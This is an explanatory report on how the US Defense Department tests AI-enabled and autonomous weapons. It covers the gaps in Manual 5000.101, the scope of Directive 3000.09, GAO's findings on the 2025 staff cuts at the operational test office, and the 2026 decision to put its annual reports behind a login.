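The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Its main limit is that it does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense intends to update it when test procedures for these mature.

There are technical reasons for this. An image either contains a tank or it doesn't, so testers can calculate precision and recall. A language model that summarises intelligence reports can produce many acceptable summaries, and someone has to judge each one. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Four fixed sets of examples don't suit a model that generates its own data by acting in a simulator.

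But the exclusion covers much of what the military now uses or is developing, including the commercial chatbots on the Department's generative AI platform (GenAI.mil) and any planning or intelligence tool built on a language model. It also covers flight software like that of the X-62A, a modified F-16 flown in mock dogfights in 2023 by AI agents trained partly by reinforcement learning. The X-62A is experimental and does not itself need an operational test, but a production aircraft with the same kind of software might.

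The exclusion does not exempt such systems from testing. The law and the general instruction still apply, so a major programme built on a language model would need an approved operational test plan. But its testers would have no AI-specific procedures to follow and no rule requiring them to withhold an independent dataset from the developer.

The manual is also inconsistent about generative AI, which it excludes. It requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, and gives "hallucinations" as an example. Its glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which is a fault of generative AI. Testers therefore have to plan for hallucinations without any procedure for measuring them.

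The manual defines AI broadly enough to include traditional linear models and decision trees, which engineers have understood for decades. CNAS warned that overly broad definitions can capture familiar older technology. It recommended identifying systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test or maintain, and giving those systems extra resources and oversight. That approach would give a language model more attention than a decision tree, but the manual covers decision trees and not language models. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) adopted a strategy to accelerate military AI, but six months later the list of manuals still showed no update.

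### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Weapons that act on their own must also comply with Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and includes guidelines for making failures rarer and less harmful. Its main test requirement is that a weapon has demonstrated "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions", according to the extracts in Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A laboratory score alone cannot meet this requirement, but the word "appropriate" does not set a specific level of performance. Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to satisfy the directive wherever it applies.

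The two documents cover different systems. The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides remotely, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The imaginary drone falls under the directive because it is armed. If it were unarmed and only reported the positions of vehicles, the manual would still apply but the directive would not. Neither document would cover an autonomous cyberattack tool built on a language model, but the Department of War issued a separate instruction on testing cyberspace capabilities on 15 July 2026.

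The 2023 version of the directive was still current in August 2026, and the Department of War's *DoW Directives* showed no changes to it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the directive's definitions need updating because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. This is a practical problem for testers because the definition determines which weapons have to meet the directive's standard.

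### Which documents bind and which advise

Defense Department instructions and manuals set out what the Department requires, while guidebooks explain how to meet those requirements, according to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Department information centre on cybersecurity. GAO describes test guidance as generally not binding.

The developmental test office published two guidebooks in 2025. One of them, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), came out on 27 February, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. It supports testing during development, when faults are cheaper to fix and the Director can only advise. The office acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that methods and tools for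 assessing AI are still emerging.

In September the Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook on autonomous systems. Its policy chapter has about three pages on Directive 3000.09 and also covers simulation and cybersecurity policy. It has no section on Manual 5000.101, which had been in force for nine months. That is understandable in a guide for developmental testers, but the omission makes it harder for them to collect data that operational testers can use later.

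The Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance on testing AI, and Manual 5000.101 also makes it responsible for policy on how to make the ethical principles testable. The office's framework for this is the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of assessments and tools for each stage of a project. The manual requires test strategies to show how a system follows the principles and refers testers to the toolkit for details.

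| Document | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.98 | Binding | General rules for operational and live fire testing |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding, except for excluded types of AI | Independent test data, attacks on AI, monitoring |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding for the weapons it covers | Demonstrated performance under realistic conditions |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Advice | Methods for testing AI during development |
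| Guidebook on autonomous systems | Advice | Methods for testing autonomy during development |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Guidance that the manual refers to | Ways to assess the ethical principles |

Developmental testers have no binding manual on AI. Their general policy is still Instruction 5000.89 from 2020. The Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Instruction 5000.98 has replaced only the parts of 5000.89 on operational and live fire testing. The one developmental test manual on the Department of War's list, from February 2026, is about cyber.

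### GAO's recommendations and the Department's replies

Manual 5000.101 requires testing to keep pace with the development of the AI model, but the Department's general test policies make this difficult. GAO found that Instruction 5000.98 requires repeated rounds of testing only for programmes on the software purchasing route, not for those on the major weapons and middle-tier routes, which account for most weapons spending. A drone whose AI model changes monthly could therefore follow a test plan that does not repeat testing as the model changes.

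In August 2024, the Defense Science Board called for continuous testing and recommended that acquisition officials build testability into new programmes and automate as much testing as possible. A DOT&E official told GAO that the board had identified problems the test community already knew about, and that the office was already acting on the recommendations through its strategy plan. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to automate as much as they can, but it does not ensure that the company designs a system that testers can test automatically.

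None of GAO's 13 recommendations is specific to AI. They apply three practices across the Department: involving testers in a programme's acquisition strategy, testing repeatedly with the help of digital twins, and getting continuing feedback from users. Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes GAO reviewed said they had not consulted testers when writing their acquisition strategies. For an AI system, this can leave testers without the training data, because the strategy shapes the contract and the contract determines whether they get it.

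| Recommendations to | Number | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The two Pentagon test offices | 3 | Partly agreed |
| Air Force | 3 | Agreed |
| Army | 3 | Agreed |
| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one |
| Under secretary for acquisition | 1 | Agreed |

The replies were less favourable than the table suggests. The Air Force agreed with all three recommendations made to it but said its existing policy already met two of them, which GAO disputed. The Navy rejected formal agreements with users because its policy already calls for collaboration with fleet operators. GAO answered that collaborating with users to set up a test does not guarantee them a say throughout it.

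The Department also argued that only acquisition policy, not test policy, can require programmes to involve testers in acquisition strategies. The Navy, too, wanted to wait for new acquisition policy before acting on two of the recommendations made to it. Progress on three recommendations therefore depends on the under secretary for acquisition carrying out a fourth. In a later review of weapon programmes, GAO reported that the Department had agreed with many of its recommendations on test and related policies since 2022 but had not fully carried them out.

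## Staff cuts, a new Director and disputes over oversight, 2025 and 2026

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after Manual 5000.101 was issued, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut staff at DOT&E, the office responsible for it. His memo limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. It also ended contractor support within seven days, Military Times reported, which stopped the work of the analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Carroll Quade took over the office on 28 May.

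Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding weapons quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year.

Accounts of the cut's size differ because they start from different totals. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*, 94 people worked in the office before the memo, 82 of them civilians. The limit of 46 cut that staff by about half. The office also lost 76% of its 126 authorised civilian posts, some of which were vacant.

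### The case for a smaller office, and the objections

The Department argued that the services already test their own weapons. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, it said the change would remove duplication, return DOT&E to "its statutory intent as an oversight body" and give the services more power. General Kenneth Wilsbach of the Air Force has similarly argued that the office should support the services, not hinder them.

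The services' operational test agencies do plan and run the tests, and a second layer of review does take time. But Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that military testers ultimately answer to their own service, whose leaders have reasons to field weapons quickly. Officials told CNN that DOT&E is the only independent auditor of equipment across all the services.

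Some critics suspected that the cuts were a response to DOT&E's decision to put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, on its oversight list. Press reports linked the two, and an October 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office repeated the allegation. The Pentagon told CNN that the cuts had "nothing to do with Golden Dome".

The Department did not publish its internal review and refused to give Warren any study behind the cuts or the estimated savings. Quade acknowledged to her that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, took part in the review. In a second letter, published in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), she and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the Department had offered no justification as of May 2026. Congress had also ordered DOT&E to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations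 act on how the reorganisation affected testing, but DOT&E had not done so by May.

### What GAO found

GAO reviewed the reorganisation between January and June 2026. Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the memo, read documents from DOT&E and the Institute for Defense Analyses, and interviewed Pentagon officials. GAO published these counts of authorised civilian posts:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
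|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first total is well below 126, perhaps because the table leaves out posts in parts of the office that the reorganisation abolished. One such part was the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and its abolition is probably the most important change for AI. Research into how to test a new kind of weapon is easy to class as "non-statutory", because the law requires the Director to judge whether tests were adequate but does not require the office to invent better ones.

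By January 2026 the cyber programme had nine of its original ten posts back, while the land area had five of 19. The office also lost its senior executive deputies, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's. It gave their roles to action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, on top of their existing work. GAO found that losing the senior posts made the services take the office less seriously in decisions about testing.

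Action officers told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, including some in fields they did not know. Military Times reported gaps in electronic warfare, one of the areas where DOT&E had planned in 2023 to try out its framework for testing AI. When work on the Institute's contract stopped, the officers lost access to its central store of test data for about two months, while many were taking over programmes from departed colleagues. The office also lost secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

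GAO's evidence for the risk to troops comes largely from these officers, who had reason to want more staff. The review does not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. It also covers all weapons and does not measure AI testing separately, so readers have to infer the effect on AI.

In August 2025 a Pentagon test organisation carried out a cyber assessment of the Department's cloud office software. As a consequence of the staff cuts, DOT&E could not observe it; its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says this was "due to staffing shortages".

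### Fewer programmes on the oversight list

The oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in one year. Some programmes had finished testing, some had ended or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Coverage therefore shrank by less than the list did, because programmes that were cancelled no longer need testing and those that merged now share an entry.

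DOT&E's own decisions are more open to question. In July 2025 it stopped overseeing a chemical weapons detector because development had stabilised. Yet according to the annual report's entry on the detector, the programme had not finished retesting hardware and software changes, including new detection algorithms meant to reduce false alarms. Testers needed those results for an accurate evaluation.

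DOT&E's oversight is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid programmes. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. An armed drone bought this way could reach troops without an independent report on whether it works. Action officers told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid operational and live fire tests.

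GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes, and whether the Director has enough authority over the office's staffing. It made no formal recommendations.

### Quade's annual report

Quade's report is dated March 2026, after the legal deadline of 31 January. It supports the faster purchasing system that Hegseth announced in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He argued that troops are in more danger while they wait for a weapon than when they receive one whose development was less certain. That argument depends on someone finding serious faults before combat, and Hegseth had cut back that work.

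Quade promised to overhaul test policy and manuals, and to judge weapons on data from their whole life cycle, including tests by contractors. The second change would give more weight to data from companies with an interest in the result.

The report describes several things that testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems still lacked:

- a credible simulated range where they could run an autonomous system's real hardware and software in realistic conditions
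- stand-ins for enemy drones, and safe test areas with radio spectrum and instruments for several uncrewed systems at once
- staff with the skills in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems
- cyber teams that understand how attackers and defenders use machine learning

Behler had made much the same complaints about ranges and skills before 2021. Quade also planned to study how recent cuts to the test workforce had affected expertise in emerging technology. DOT&E listed as complete a task from the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

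The office continued to review systems in fiscal 2025, approving 87 individual test plans and publishing 28 evaluations, though in ten of those it lacked the data for a full assessment. It judged four of 11 systems operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years, and three of 13 suitable, compared with 48%. With so few systems, the drop in effectiveness could easily be due to chance. If the underlying rate were still 53%, four or fewer of 11 systems would be judged effective about 20% of the time. The drop in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, because the equivalent probability is about 6%. Neither figure separates systems that use AI from those that don't.

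### No findings yet on autonomy

The MQ-25 Stingray is a carrier-based uncrewed aircraft that will refuel Navy jets. DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* contains no findings on autonomy, though the aircraft would be a natural candidate for such an assessment. DOT&E had not approved any detailed operational test plan and had too little data to judge whether the aircraft was effective, suitable or survivable.

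The entry does show that the office can still reject a service's evidence. After production delays, the Navy wanted to support its decision to begin production with an assessment based on flights by a Boeing prototype between 2019 and 2021. DOT&E judged this inadequate. The prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications from the Navy's aircraft, Boeing had flown it from its own ground station rather than the Lockheed Martin one the fleet will use, and DOT&E had not observed the flights. DOT&E wanted an assessment with representative aircraft that included flying from a carrier, and in November 2025 it approved a new test master plan. The same objections would apply to a developer's own results with an earlier version of an AI model.

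The Army's Air Launched Effects are small drones that an aircraft releases in flight to act as decoys or to find and report targets. DOT&E could not make even a preliminary assessment of them in its fiscal 2024 entry because the programme was immature and had not undergone operational testing.

### Henninger's plans

Amy Henninger succeeded Quade in March 2026. In her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, she had set out four ideas for testing AI.

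The first was to treat the training data pipeline as part of the weapon. The pipeline is the process of collecting images, labelling them and feeding them to the model. For the imaginary drone, testers would check how the finished model performs, but also who labelled the photographs of lorries and whether an enemy could have inserted false ones.

She also wanted to test how fast a developer can retrain a model. If the enemy repaints its vehicles, a drone that can be retrained in three days is a better weapon than one that needs three months, even if both score the same on the day of the test. Retraining speed is therefore a quality of the weapon, as well as a nuisance for testers. The measure should include retesting time, because a system that is retrained in three days and then waits a month for testers takes over a month to adapt.

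Her other two ideas, attacking the model as an enemy would and continuing to test after fielding, already appear in Manual 5000.101, but carrying them out still requires people.

Henninger also proposed using generative AI in testing, and digital tools for routine work so that staff could concentrate on harder analysis. She wanted the office to speed up the delivery of better weapons "beyond merely validating programs". One of her measures of progress was a shorter time from concept to field testing, which would not show whether testers were finding more or fewer faults. She promised to review the office's staffing and report her findings to the committee. In June 2026, GAO reported that an analysis of workforce and workload was under way.

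Little else is public about her first months. DOT&E released an updated oversight list in May 2026. Her most visible decision came on 30 July, when she restricted access to the office's annual reports, according to 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

### The reports that went behind a login

A copy of DOT&E's *Publications* page from 26 July 2026 lists an annual report for every year from 2000 to 2025. Four days later the office removed the links, and the press reported the removal in August. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the identity card for military staff and some contractors, to use the official collection. The office also removed the public link to the oversight list.

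The files themselves stayed on the website for a time. On 17 August, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) could still open them by entering their web addresses directly, and it posted copies for the public. A defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would appear only on the restricted site.

The Department justified this by arguing that adversaries could use AI tools to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American weapons. The worry is reasonable in principle, because a model can read 26 long reports in minutes and match their findings with other sources. But foreign governments have had years to download the old reports, so hiding them now protects very little. Restricting future reports could protect more, but the public would lose its main independent account of which weapons work.

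Restricting the website also seems to conflict with the law. Section 139 requires an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no controls on its distribution. POGO pointed to a second statute, which requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. Henninger had told the Senate that she would promote "transparency with Congress and stakeholders". Congress can still receive the reports, but outside researchers lose an easy way to check whether a fault persists from one year to the next.

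### Faster adoption, few evaluators

While DOT&E shrank, the Department sped up its use of AI. Its January 2026 strategy called for adopting new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) within 30 days of release. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the strategy also set up a board that can waive testing rules that are not in statute. The board cannot waive the legal requirement for an operational test before full-rate production, but it could presumably waive the rules on independent test data in Manual 5000.101, because the manual is Department policy.

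Kane and Chaudhry supported removing many of the old barriers, but argued that the Department had not built the capacity to evaluate what it was adopting. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting software, to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May the Department increased the number of authorised suppliers of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it.

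Testers cannot easily get help from the Chief Digital and AI Office. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to a GAO review published in October and reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates them did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Manual 5000.101 relies on the office for policy on how to test the ethical principles, so the office's staff shortage also leaves a gap in the manual.

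### Congress and the budget

Congress responded to the cuts with section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The section requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to provide for contracts with research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. The administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft.

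Warren and Norcross argued that GAO's findings show the Department is not meeting section 904. In their August letter they asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. Among other things, they asked what the Department would do about weapons that reach troops without a documented evaluation, and how DOT&E would measure its own performance if AI took over some staff duties. In his memo, Hegseth treated 30 civilians as enough to carry out the duties in the statute, but the action officers who spoke to GAO were struggling to cover a list that was already a third shorter.
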